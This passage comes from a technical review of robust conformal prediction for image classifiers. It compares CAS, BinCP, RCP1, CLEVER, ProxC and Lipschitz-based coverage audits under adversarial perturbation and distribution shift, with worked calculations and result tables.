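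CAS also corrects for sampling error by bounding the scores of all calibration images at once, which Yan and colleagues had considered impractical. They point out that if 10,000 separate bounds each hold with probability 0.999, they all hold together with a probability of about 0.000045. The remedy is to make each bound more reliable. Reducing each failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ increases Hoeffding's margin by only 53%, from 0.116 to 0.177 with 256 copies per image. At that failure probability, the margin is 0.028 with 10,000 copies per image, the number Zargarbashi and colleagues used (author's calculation).

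Sampling error still accounts for much of the size of the sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured this for an attacker who may alter every calibration image, a case CAS can handle with the same lower bounds. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, correcting for sampling error increased the average set size from 2.47 to 3.17 labels at a budget of 0.12, and from 4.48 to 7.32 at a budget of 0.25.

More labels make the problem worse because the error bounds have to hold for all of them at once. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* reports that CAS returned every label on ImageNet with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, so it is unsurprising that CAS also returned full sets with 1,024 copies in the comparison with lip-rcp.

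### Counting copies instead of averaging scores

BinCP (binarized conformal prediction) reduces the sampling error by checking only whether each noisy copy passes a threshold. In terms of nonconformity scores, it works as follows.

1. Fix a share p, for example 0.6.
2. For each calibration image, find the lowest value that the true-label scores of 60% of its noisy copies do not exceed.
3. Take the usual conformal quantile of these values as the threshold q.
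4. At test time, admit every label for which at least h(0.6) of the copies score at most q.

With ε/σ = 0.5, h(0.6) is 0.40. If 60% of the clean image's copies pass for the true label, at least 40% of the attacked image's copies must pass, so the label stays in the set. If calibration gives q = 0.55 and 45 of 100 copies of an attacked photograph score at most 0.55 for "cat", "cat" enters the robust set, although the ordinary rule, which requires 60, would exclude it. (Sampling error would lower the requirement further.)

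Because h depends only on p and ε/σ, the defender evaluates it only once, however many images or labels there are. CAS must compute at least one bound for every calibration image. BinCP also accepts scores without a fixed range, such as raw logits.

Counting passes also allows a tighter correction. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count and is narrow when the count is near zero or the total. If none of 150 copies passes and the error probability is 0.001, it gives an upper bound of 4.5% on the true share, compared with 15.2% from Hoeffding's inequality (author's calculation). As in CAS, the intervals must hold simultaneously for all calibration images and all labels of the test image.

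With these changes, about 150 copies are enough to produce small sets on CIFAR-10. The paper's ImageNet experiments suggest that most of the gain comes from the sampling correction and little from a better bound on the attack. Without a correction for sampling error, CAS and BinCP gave similar sets. The correction made CAS's sets considerably larger but left BinCP's close to their uncorrected size.

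For ℓ1 budgets, BinCP can avoid the correction by using a form of uniform noise for which a program can compute the share of passing copies exactly. The resulting sets are much smaller than with normal noise.

### One noisy copy per image

RCP1, the method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, applies h to the coverage probability, so unlike the previous methods, it doesn't need to estimate anything about each image.

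Suppose the defender adds one random draw of noise to each calibration image and to the test image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction. The noisy examples are still exchangeable, so coverage on unattacked test images is at least the calibration target, 1 − α′. Coverage under attack follows from three observations.

- For a given test image and threshold, the true label enters with some probability β over the fresh noise. Whether it enters is a yes-or-no function of the noisy image, so an attack cannot reduce β below h(β).
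- β differs between images, and nobody knows it for any of them. Its average, however, is at least 1 − α′.
- Because h is convex, the average of h(β) is at least h of the average, and therefore at least h(1 − α′).

The defender only has to choose α′ so that h(1 − α′) = 1 − α, which gives

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + ε/σ).

When ε/σ = 0.5, calibrating for Φ(1.28 + 0.5) = 96.3% coverage with one noisy copy per image guarantees 90% coverage under attack. The calibration target rises to 98.9% for ε/σ = 1 and 99.7% for ε/σ = 1.5.

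The argument doesn't depend on the form of the answer, so it also works for regression intervals. The paper extends it to image segmentation, where the defender limits the average share of an object's pixels that a mask misses. For pedestrians in street scenes, who took up an average of 1.6% of the pixels, making the mask robust at ε = 0.06 increased its size from 18.9% to 25.2% of the image.

RCP1 gives a weaker guarantee than the earlier methods. If RSCP with exact averages covers the clean image, it also covers every attacked version. RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break this guarantee. RCP1 can also give the same image a short list on one run and a long one on the next, and the paper shows that this variation is much larger than for BinCP with 150 copies.

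The bound can also be far too conservative. Suppose the true label always enters the prediction set for 90% of images and never does for the other 10%. Since h(1) = 1, no attack within the budget can reduce coverage below 90%, yet the formula guarantees only h(0.9) = 78%. Real classifiers lie between this case and the worst case, in which every image has the same β.

### Set sizes

The table lists results for a 90% coverage target and ℓ2 budgets. All the networks are ResNets trained on noisy images. A dash means the source gives no coverage figure.

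| Data set | Method | Copies per image | σ | ε | Average set size | Coverage without an attack on the test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RSCP+ | 256 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 10 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | RSCP+, transformed score | 256 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.29 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CAS, attack on all calibration images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3.17 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.65 | 96.1% |
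| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 2.94 | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.18 | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.74 | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.30 | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | RSCP+, transformed score and training | 256 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 18.3 | – |
| ImageNet | RSCP+, transformed score, Bernstein | 256 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 59.1 | – |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 18.2 | 93.6% |
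| Several | BinCP | about 70 to 110 | 0.5 | several | similar to RCP1 | – |

On CIFAR-10, RCP1's sets are only about 15% larger than those of RSCP+ with 256 copies at nearly the same budget. BinCP gives smaller sets than RCP1 if the defender can use more than about 110 copies. The CAS row uses a different score that tends to give larger sets, so it does not show that CAS is worse than RCP1.

The RCP1 rows also show the trade-off in choosing σ. The weaker noise (σ = 0.25) gives smaller sets at a budget of 0.12, but the stronger noise (σ = 0.5) gives smaller sets at a budget of 0.25. At a budget of 0.37, the sets contain all ten labels with the weaker noise and 4.5 labels with the stronger noise.

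Those sets are full because RCP1 needs a calibration target of 99.71% there, and the roughly 205 calibration images used in each run give a finite threshold only for targets up to 99.51%. The same limit explains why the sets are full at a budget of 0.75 with σ = 0.5 but contain 6.3 labels on average when the coverage target is 85% instead of 90%. A thousand calibration images would give a finite threshold in all these cases. The size of the calibration set therefore affects the final performance at large budgets (author's calculation), although the paper states that it has no effect.

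On ImageNet, RCP1's sets average 18.2 labels at a budget of 0.12, and 38% of them contain at most five. The 1-Lipschitz network of Massena and colleagues averaged 111 labels at a budget of 0.02. Both methods use one pass per image. The networks and the type of guarantee differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain sets about a sixth the size at six times the budget. For smaller budgets on CIFAR-10, the RCP1 paper reports smaller sets than both VRCP and lip-rcp. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because RCP1 ran on a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy and used a diffusion model as denoiser.

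Needing only one copy of each image helps large models most. On one H100 graphics processor, the paper's ImageNet models, a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter transformer, take 33 seconds to process 1,000 images with one copy each and 71 minutes with 128 copies each.

Certifying a single top label by smoothing still takes far more passes. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 passes per ImageNet image to reach a certified accuracy of 56.1% at a budget of 0.14, then replace most of those passes with a calibrated approximation.

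## Can sampled or calibrated estimates replace a proven bound?

The quickest way to estimate a trained network's Lipschitz constant is to compute its gradient at many inputs and take the largest norm. This works for any architecture with gradients and needs one forward and one backward pass per input. But the estimate can only equal the true constant or fall below it, even with an optimiser like the one Luo and colleagues use. A defender who uses it as L may therefore correct the scores by too little.

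### Extrapolating from a sample

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate the part of the maximum that a sample misses. Their CLEVER score estimates how far an attacker must move an image to change its top label c to another label j, using the gap between the two logits, g(x) = f(x)_c − f(x)_j.

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image and record the largest gradient norm of g among them.
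2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This type of distribution has an upper end point, which serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L.
4. Return g(x)/L as the estimated safe distance, or 5 if that is smaller.

Step 3 relies on extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches a limiting distribution, that limit belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the family with a finite upper end point because gradient norms in the ball are bounded. The fitted end point can lie above every observed gradient norm, so the estimate of L can be too high or too low, and the user does not know which.

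For nearly all images, a statistical test found no conflict between the maxima and the fitted distribution. The test covers only the sampled points, so it can't rule out steep regions that the sample missed. The sample also contains almost no points close to the image. For a CIFAR image, the chance that a random point in the ball of radius 5 lies within 4.9 of the centre is about 10⁻²⁷ (author's calculation). CLEVER therefore measures slopes at a distance of almost exactly 5, although successful attacks on such images often need a distance below 1.

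A CLEVER score is too high if an attack succeeds at a smaller distance, so a stronger attack could expose errors that a weaker one misses. Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. On ImageNet with ℓ2 distances, the attack showed that the score was too high for at most 4% of images with ResNet-50 and MobileNet, but for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3, depending on the target label. They describe the gaps in these cases as fairly small. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, however, the score for the runner-up label averaged 0.599, while the attack succeeded at an average distance of only 0.262.

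### A "robust" set that loses coverage

A one-dimensional example shows what such an error does to a prediction set. Suppose the input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label's score is

s(x) = 0.1 + 0.2x, plus 0.6 if x is above 0.95.

The score stays continuous if the extra 0.6 builds up linearly between 0.95 and 0.95 + 10⁻⁹. The slope is then about 600 million in that interval and 0.2 everywhere else. CLEVER draws 512,000 random points for one image and target label, and that many points would all miss the interval with probability 99.95%. If they did, every batch maximum would be 0.2, so extrapolation could not reveal a steeper slope. An optimiser would not help either, because the slope is constant around every sampled point.

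With a 90% target and a large calibration set, the threshold is q = s(0.9) = 0.28. For a budget of ε = 0.2, the defender adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and gets a threshold of 0.32. Without the jump, this correction would restore coverage to exactly 90% when an attacker adds 0.2 to every input. With the jump, the attack moves every input above 0.75 past 0.95, where the score is at least 0.89. The set then misses the true label for those inputs, which are a quarter of the total, so coverage is 75%.

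The exact global constant would keep the guarantee but put every label in every set. A verifier that computes the lowest score within 0.2 of the altered input would also keep the guarantee and could give smaller sets.

### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." In his counterexample, he rounds each input to a vulnerable network to one of, say, 255 levels. The rounding barely changes the predictions, but the gradient is now zero at almost every input, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. A rounded function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it falls outside CLEVER's stated scope. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the constant finite, and if the ramps are narrow enough, a finite sample will almost certainly miss them.

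This problem, called gradient masking, can also occur by accident. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the slope of a saturated sigmoid can round to exactly zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. These designers can keep the rounding in the forward pass and treat its slope as 1 in the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. CLEVER also uses logits rather than softmax outputs, which avoids saturation in the last layer. They tested the approximation on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet. With it, reducing the colours from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average score for the runner-up label from 0.142 to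 0.102, so the rounding no longer produced a false gain in robustness.

Weng and colleagues conclude that this resolves Goodfellow's concerns. It does for a rounding layer that the designer knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates once the user removes such a layer, and the result is still an estimate. In the one-dimensional example, the jump belongs to the score itself, so there is no separate layer to replace. The reply also introduces a second-order score based on the curvature of g, but that score also takes its largest curvature from a sample.

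### Covering most perturbations instead of all

Other methods prove a weaker guarantee without a Lipschitz constant. One is aPRCP, from *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which accounts for a chosen share 1 − α̃ of the perturbations in the ball around each input. If α̃ is set to 0, the method must cover every perturbation, which brings back the problem of finding the highest score in the ball.

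A "share" of perturbations only has a meaning under some probability distribution, such as the uniform distribution over the ball. The basic idea is to take a quantile of quantiles:

1. For each calibration image, draw many random perturbations and find the value that a share 1 − α̃ of the true-label scores do not exceed.
2. Take the usual conformal quantile of these values as the threshold.

Ignoring sampling error, the rank argument then shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains a new image's true label for at least a fraction 1 − α̃ of the image's perturbations. If α and α̃ are both 5%, the set for a random perturbation of a random image contains the true label with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.

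This guarantee covers perturbations drawn from the distribution used in calibration, which may be a good model of sensor noise. It gives almost no protection against an attacker when the input has many dimensions. For a CIFAR image, only about one in 70 million uniformly random perturbations moves the image by more than a tenth of the perturbation budget in any given direction (author's calculation). An attacker who knows the gradient can use the whole budget in the most harmful direction. Every successful attack could therefore fall within the fraction α̃ of perturbations that the guarantee leaves out, even if α̃ is one in a million.

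### Calibrating against a known attack

Calibrating on attacked images restores the ordinary guarantee only if the attacker uses the same procedure at the same strength. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* analyses what happens when the attack strength in calibration, ε_cal, differs from the strength at test time, ε_test.

The paper approximates the change in the score by the gradient norm times the strength of the attack. Coverage rises with ε_cal, because a stronger calibration attack gives a higher threshold. Coverage stays within ±β of the target over an interval of test strengths whose length is

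β / (‖∇f‖ · F′(q)),

where ‖∇f‖ is the gradient norm at the test input and F′(q) is the density of true-label scores at the threshold. Suppose the gradient norm is 4, F′(q) is 0.5 and the user accepts coverage between 87% and 93%. The interval is then 0.015 long (author's calculation). A higher ε_cal moves this interval towards stronger attacks but does not lengthen it. Weaker attacks than the interval allows for are harmless, but the sets are then larger than necessary.

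The approximation applies to smooth networks and weak attacks. It has the same weakness as gradient sampling, because it uses the slope at one input instead of the steepest slope in the ball. The proofs use ℓ2 attacks, while the experiments use the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by up to ε in a single step. The paper argues that its guarantees do not depend on the particular attack or norm. The defender can calibrate on any attack, but the guarantees hold only if the attacker uses the same one. If the defender calibrates on single-step attacks and the attacker uses PGD with many steps, the scores can rise further than calibration allowed for.

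### Calibrating the measured change in the logits

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) also replaces the Lipschitz constant with measurements, but for a fixed list of harmless image changes: rotating the image by 2 degrees, raising its brightness or contrast by 10%, adding weak noise, blurring it slightly, or compressing it as a JPEG. The guarantee concerns the top label rather than a prediction set.

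Let the margin γ be the lead of the top logit over the next one. A change to the image can flip the top label only if it moves the logit vector by at least γ/√2 in the ℓ2 norm. A Lipschitz constant would bound this movement by L · ε. Kalita and Singh calibrate it instead:

1. Apply all six changes to each of n calibration images, which need no labels, and record √2 times the largest movement of the logits.
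2. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−β)⌉-th smallest of these values as the threshold.
3. Certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold.

If one of the six changes flips a certified image, that image's value from step 1 must be above the threshold. By the rank argument, this happens with probability at most β. Certifying a new image takes a single forward pass, because the defender doesn't need to compute its altered versions.

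With β = 5%, the method certified an average of 23.2% of images over 84 runs. The share of images that it certified but that then flipped did not exceed 0.3% in any run. The certified share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of photographs with ten classes.

These changes are far larger than the budgets of the methods based on proven bounds. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, a 2-degree rotation has an average ℓ2 norm of 15.2. An ordinary network could not keep its labels under every perturbation of that size, since the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 change of less than 1 to succeed in the ImageNet tests by Weng and colleagues. The norm is also a poor guide to how many predictions a perturbation will flip. JPEG compression moved the CIFAR-10 images about half as far in ℓ2 norm as the brightness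 change did (9.3 against 19.1), yet it flipped 21.7% of the convolutional networks' predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness.

The same approach would also work for conformal prediction sets. The defender would score the true label on all six altered versions of each calibration image and calibrate on the highest score for each image. Coverage would then hold for a test image altered in any of the six ways (author's inference).

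The guarantee covers only these six operations at the calibrated strengths, not a 3-degree rotation or an attack. Kalita and Singh do not claim adversarial robustness, and their experiments show why. They tried to detect attacked images by checking whether the prediction was unstable under the six operations. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this check ranked an image attacked with PGD as less stable than a random clean image 76% of the time. When the attacker also optimised for stability, that figure fell to 67%, and the attack still changed 86% of the predictions. Weighting stability more heavily hid the attack completely but reduced its success rate to 9%.

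### A cheap substitute for a sound certificate

ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, uses a sound certificate for calibration and a test that takes little compute afterwards. It certifies that an attack has not changed the top label, but does not produce conformal sets.

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled clean images.
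2. Add one random draw of noise to each image. The cheap test, or proxy, approves an image if the softmax output for its predicted label exceeds a cut-off λ.
3. Count the images that the proxy approves but smoothing did not certify. Choose the lowest λ for which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most h(α).

The function h(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − ε/σ) comes from randomized smoothing and is used here because an attacker can also raise the probability that the proxy approves an image. With α = 5%, ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, h(α) is 2.7%. Among 500 calibration images, the proxy may therefore approve at most 12 that smoothing did not certify (author's calculation). If the average probability of such an approval is at most 2.7% on clean images, no attack within the budget can raise it above 5%. Approving a certified image does no harm, because no attack within the budget can flip its label.

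The resulting guarantee is that false approvals, meaning inputs that the proxy approves although an attack has changed their label, make up at most 5% of all inputs on average. The attacker may know the network and the clean image and choose any perturbation in the ball, but must choose it before the defender draws the noise. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14.

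| Method | Images certified | Passes to certify | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing for rejected images | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

The label still takes 50 passes because it comes from a vote over noisy copies, so the total saving is a factor of 39 rather than 1,950. The combined method certifies more images than smoothing alone because it includes the 2.3% that passed only the proxy check. Some of these may be robust images that smoothing could not certify.

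The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, not of approved inputs. If the proxy approves 56.1% of inputs, up to 8.9% of its approvals could be false. At a budget of 0.5, it approves 29.0%, and up to 17% of them could be false (author's calculation, assuming that an attack does not change the share of inputs approved).

Larger budgets also need more calibration images. At a budget of 0.75, h(α) is 0.08%, so even a proxy with no false approvals would need about 1,200 images to meet the condition in step 3. This is probably why the basic method has no reported result at that budget. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image certifies 38.9% of images at the same budget with a vision transformer, and its proxy still needs only one pass per test image.

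### When an average is enough

An average guarantee suits a system that handles many inputs of similar importance and can tolerate a known rate of errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using one to audit large data sets, monitor robustness and decide which inputs need the computationally intensive certificate. For accidental changes such as compression, the defender can calibrate on data with those changes and does not need a Lipschitz constant.

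An attacker who can choose which images to send may defeat an average guarantee. If ProxC's false approvals fall mostly in a few classes, the attacker can send only images from those classes. Resending the same image can also work, because ProxC draws new noise for every query. If an altered image has a 5% chance of approval each time, 50 attempts give the attacker a 92% chance of at least one approval. A defender can limit the number of attempts, but the calibrated error rate does not account for repeated attempts.

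A sound certificate for a single prediction does not have this weakness, because no attack within the budget can flip a prediction it certifies. Robust conformal sets still have it in part, since their coverage is also an average over clean images. But with a sound lower bound on the scores, a robust set can miss the true label only if the ordinary set for the clean image also misses it. An attacker can therefore search for images on which conformal prediction already fails, but perturbing other images creates no new failures.

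## If the prediction set is left unchanged, how much coverage can a perturbation or a shift in the data remove?

If robust prediction sets are too large, a user can keep the ordinary sets and calculate how far their coverage could fall under perturbation. For example, sets with a 90% coverage target might be guaranteed to stay above 80% for every perturbation within the budget. A loose Lipschitz bound lowers the guaranteed coverage instead of enlarging the sets.

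### Two sets that bracket the coverage

Massena and colleagues define two sets around a clean input x. The conservative set is the robust set from before, built with the exact lowest score in the ball of radius ε. The restrictive set contains every label whose highest score in the ball is at most q. An attacker can move x only within the ball, so a label in the restrictive set always stays in the ordinary set, and a label outside the conservative set can never enter it:

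restrictive set at x ⊆ ordinary set at the attacked input ⊆ conservative set at x.

The coverage under any attack is therefore at least the share of clean inputs whose restrictive set contains the true label, and at most the share whose conservative set contains it.

With a Lipschitz bound, the defender adds c = L_n · L_s · ε to each score for the restrictive set and subtracts it for the conservative set. Suppose c = 0.2 for the two photographs from the first example, where q = 0.55. The first photograph has scores of 0.10 for cat, 0.93 for dog and 0.97 for fox. Both of its sets are {cat}, so no attack within the budget can remove "cat" or add another label. The second has scores of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.96. Its conservative set is {cat, dog}, but its restrictive set is empty, so an attack might remove either label.

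If F(t) is again the share of true-label scores that are at most t, the lower limit on coverage is F(q − c).

A loose bound weakens the coverage guarantee for ordinary sets more gradually than it enlarges robust sets. In the earlier example with q = 0.70, an exact bound gave c = 0.05, and a bound six times too large gave c = 0.30, which put every label in the robust set. If 0.5% of the true labels have scores in each interval of width 0.01 below q, the guaranteed coverage of the ordinary sets is 87.5% with the exact bound and 75% with the loose one (author's calculation). The 75% figure is pessimistic but still useful. The guarantee becomes worthless only when c reaches 0.70, because no score is below zero.

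### Auditing with separate data

F is unknown, so the defender estimates it from m labelled evaluation examples not used in training or calibration. Each example has a critical budget, the smallest ε at which an attack might remove its true label. For an example with score s below q, this budget is (q − s)/(L_n · L_s) under the Lipschitz bound. With q = 0.55 and L_n · L_s = 2, scores of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50 give critical budgets of 0.225, 0.10 and 0.025. The estimated lower limit on coverage at any ε is the share of examples whose critical budget is at least ε, so one pass through the evaluation data gives the limit for every ε.

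The estimate could be too high by chance. Massena and colleagues correct it with the exact binomial distribution, as in the Clopper–Pearson interval. Their audit theorem allows a total failure probability of δ and gives each binomial bound a failure probability of

δ′ = δ / (2m − 2).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluation data, the corrected lower and upper limits hold simultaneously for every budget ε and every attack, so the user need not choose ε before the audit. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, a score that varies continuously with the input, and a closed, convex input space. It bounds the coverage of the threshold actually in use, whereas the ordinary conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets.

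The main theorem's formula omits a 1/m term that its proof requires. The proof in the appendix picks at most m − 1 budgets at which the true limit crosses a multiple of 1/m and applies a binomial bound at each. The limit can still change by up to 1/m between neighbouring budgets, so the appendix theorems subtract 1/m from the lower limit and add 1/m to the upper one. The main theorem follows from these two results, so its formula should include the same correction, which is 0.02 percentage points for 5,000 evaluation examples and 1 percentage point for 100.

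The binomial correction is much larger. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.0001, an observed share of 90% gives a guaranteed share of about 87.5%. An audit at a single budget chosen in advance would give about 88.3%, so covering all budgets lowers the guaranteed share by less than one point. With 35,000 examples, the total correction is about one point (author's calculation).

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an estimated distribution curve, would also work, because the lower limit is an estimated distribution curve for the critical budgets. It needs no 1/m term. For 5,000 examples, its margin is 3.1 points at every coverage level, while the binomial margin is 2.5 points near 90% and about 4 points near 50% (author's calculation).

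### The error in earlier coverage bounds

Gendler and colleagues had already given a lower bound, their Theorem 2, on the coverage of ordinary prediction sets under attack. Massena and colleagues say that this theorem is wrong as stated, and that Zargarbashi and colleagues repeat the mistake in the second part of Proposition 5.1 of the paper that introduced CAS.

Theorem 2 proposes τ as a lower bound on coverage averaged over all possible calibration sets. That average is a fixed number, but τ is computed from the calibration data and can exceed it for some calibration sets. The proof relies on a lemma that holds only when τ is fixed in advance.

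As a simplified example, suppose the true-label scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the defender calibrates on 100 examples with a 90% target, and an attack can raise every score by 0.05. Average coverage under attack is then 85.1%. If the defender reuses the calibration examples and computes the share that score at most q − 0.05, that share exceeds 85.1% for about 44% of calibration sets (author's calculation), and in those cases it is not a lower bound on average coverage under attack.

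Massena and colleagues call the problem a form of overfitting, because the same examples set the threshold and measure its coverage. They remove it by measuring coverage on a separate evaluation set. The criticism applies to bounds on the coverage of unchanged sets and does not affect the argument for enlarged sets.

### The audit on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues calibrated on 3,000 images and audited on 5,000 others, repeating this over 20 random splits with δ = 0.0001. They compared Lipschitz bounds on a 1-Lipschitz network with bounds from the verifier CROWN on a smaller network suited to verification. The Lipschitz bounds guaranteed more coverage under attack. Because the networks differed, as in their comparison of robust sets, this may be partly because the 1-Lipschitz network is harder to attack.

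On ImageNet, they calibrated on 15,000 images and audited on 35,000. Only the 1-Lipschitz network was practical at this scale. They plot the guaranteed coverage against ε for each data set and conclude that the prediction sets stay small and informative, but don't give coverage figures.

Their robust sets allow a rough estimate. Raising the threshold by the correction increased coverage from about 90% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 and to 97.4% on ImageNet at ε = 0.02. If about as many true-label scores lie within that distance below the threshold as above it, the audit would guarantee about 85% coverage on CIFAR-10 and 83% on ImageNet, before the binomial correction (author's estimate). An ImageNet user would then choose between a guarantee of 90% with 111 labels per set and one of roughly 82% with the network's smaller ordinary sets.

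The coverage measured under an attack limits how much coverage any audit can guarantee. Gendler and colleagues measured 27% coverage when they attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 prediction sets, so no sound method could guarantee appreciably more than that for the same sets at the same perturbation budget.

### From perturbed inputs to shifted data

Inputs can also change without an attacker, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner. The new images then come from a different distribution and may not have clean versions. The same argument works if the old and new examples can be paired so that each pair shares a label and has inputs at most ρ apart. The smallest ρ that allows such a pairing is called the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

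If the score has Lipschitz constant L, the scores in each pair differ by at most L · ρ. Coverage on the new data is therefore at least F(q − L · ρ). If the density of the old true-label scores never exceeds C, at most a share C · L · ρ of them can lie between q − L · ρ and q, so

loss of coverage ≤ C · L · ρ.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves this bound for classifiers, assuming that the shift does not change how common each label is. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.02, the bound allows coverage to fall by 4 percentage points if L = 1 and by 40 if L = 10. If L = 25, it allows a fall of 100 points and is vacuous.

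As before, rescaling the scores does not help, because C rises as L falls. A defender with labelled data from the old distribution can get a tighter bound by estimating F(q − L · ρ) directly. C is the highest density anywhere, and the density just below the threshold may be much lower. If the density there is 0.5 instead of 2, the loss in the first case is at most 1 percentage point.

### A small move for every example and a large one for a few

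Some shifts do not fit this description. A new camera may change every image slightly while a few images have wrong labels or show something entirely new. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for both kinds of change. Their set of possible new distributions, named after the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, contains everything that two steps can produce:

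1. Move each example by a distance of at most ε.
2. Replace a share r of the examples with anything at all.

Setting r = 0 gives the ∞-Wasserstein shift, and setting ε = 0 gives a shift in total variation, which is the smallest share of examples that must change to turn one distribution into the other. Older methods based on f-divergences, such as the chi-square divergence, can only describe new data that fall where the old distribution already put some probability. If a new camera changes every image into one that the old distribution could not produce, these methods cannot describe the shift, but ε can still be small.

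The framework reduces a shift in images to a shift in a single number. If the score is k-Lipschitz, step 1 changes each score by at most k · ε, and step 2 still replaces a share r of the scores. The worst cases over all such shifts in the scores have simple formulas. The coverage of the unchanged sets can fall to

F(q − kε) − r,

and the threshold that restores coverage 1 − α is

(the 1 − α + r quantile of the old scores) + kε.

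Suppose the target coverage is 90%, kε = 0.05 and r = 0.03. If each interval of width 0.01 just below q contains the scores of 0.5% of the true labels, coverage can fall to 90 − 2.5 − 3 = 84.5%. To restore 90% coverage, the defender sets the threshold to the 93% quantile of the old scores plus 0.05. With r = 0, the two formulas reduce to the earlier restrictive limit F(q − c) and robust threshold q + c. If r is at least α, no finite threshold is enough, because the replaced examples alone can use up the permitted errors.

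These formulas are exact for shifts in the scores but only conservative bounds for shifts in the data. A k-Lipschitz score moves by at most kε, but there may be no change to the images that moves every score that far in the harmful direction. With n calibration points, the guaranteed coverage is lower by at most about 1/n, which Aolaritei and colleagues offset with a slightly higher calibration level. For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and r = 0.03, that level is 90.2% instead of 90%.

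### What remains when k disappears

After proving that shifts carry over to the scores, Aolaritei and colleagues drop k from the notation and define the shift directly in the scores, so ε becomes the largest distance a score can move. This simplifies the formulas, but someone who knows how much the images can change still needs the Lipschitz constant k to find out how much the scores can change. Bounding k for a deep network is the hardest part of the problem, and it is left to the user, who also has to supply r.

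In their experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, they avoided the problem by choosing k by hand. They added random noise between −u and u to every colour value, with u = 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and replaced 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the labels with a neighbouring one. They set r to the share of altered labels and ε to k · u. Estimating k from data gave a bound that they call rather loose, so they used k = 2. Coverage then stayed at or above 90% in every test, while ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shifts grew.

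The value k = 2 works because random noise is far less harmful than an attack. For a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with u = 1 has a typical ℓ2 length of 224 (author's calculation). If noise of that length raises a score by at most 2, the slope in the direction of the noise is at most about 0.009. The network's slope in the worst direction can be thousands of times larger, so the experiment does not show that k = 2 protects against an attacker who may change each value by u.

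Even this correction is substantial. The score is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, so raising the threshold by 2 divides the minimum probability for inclusion in the set by about 7.4. A minimum of 5%, for example, would fall to about 0.7%.

In another experiment on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, the shift came from new camera positions, so u was not known. Aolaritei and colleagues tried a grid of values with ε from 0 to 2 and r from 0 to 0.02. The sets contained about 7 labels along the line in this grid where measured coverage was 90%. Finding that line requires labelled images from the new cameras, and a user who has those could calibrate on them instead. They leave a method for estimating ε and r to future work.

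### When only the average distance is known

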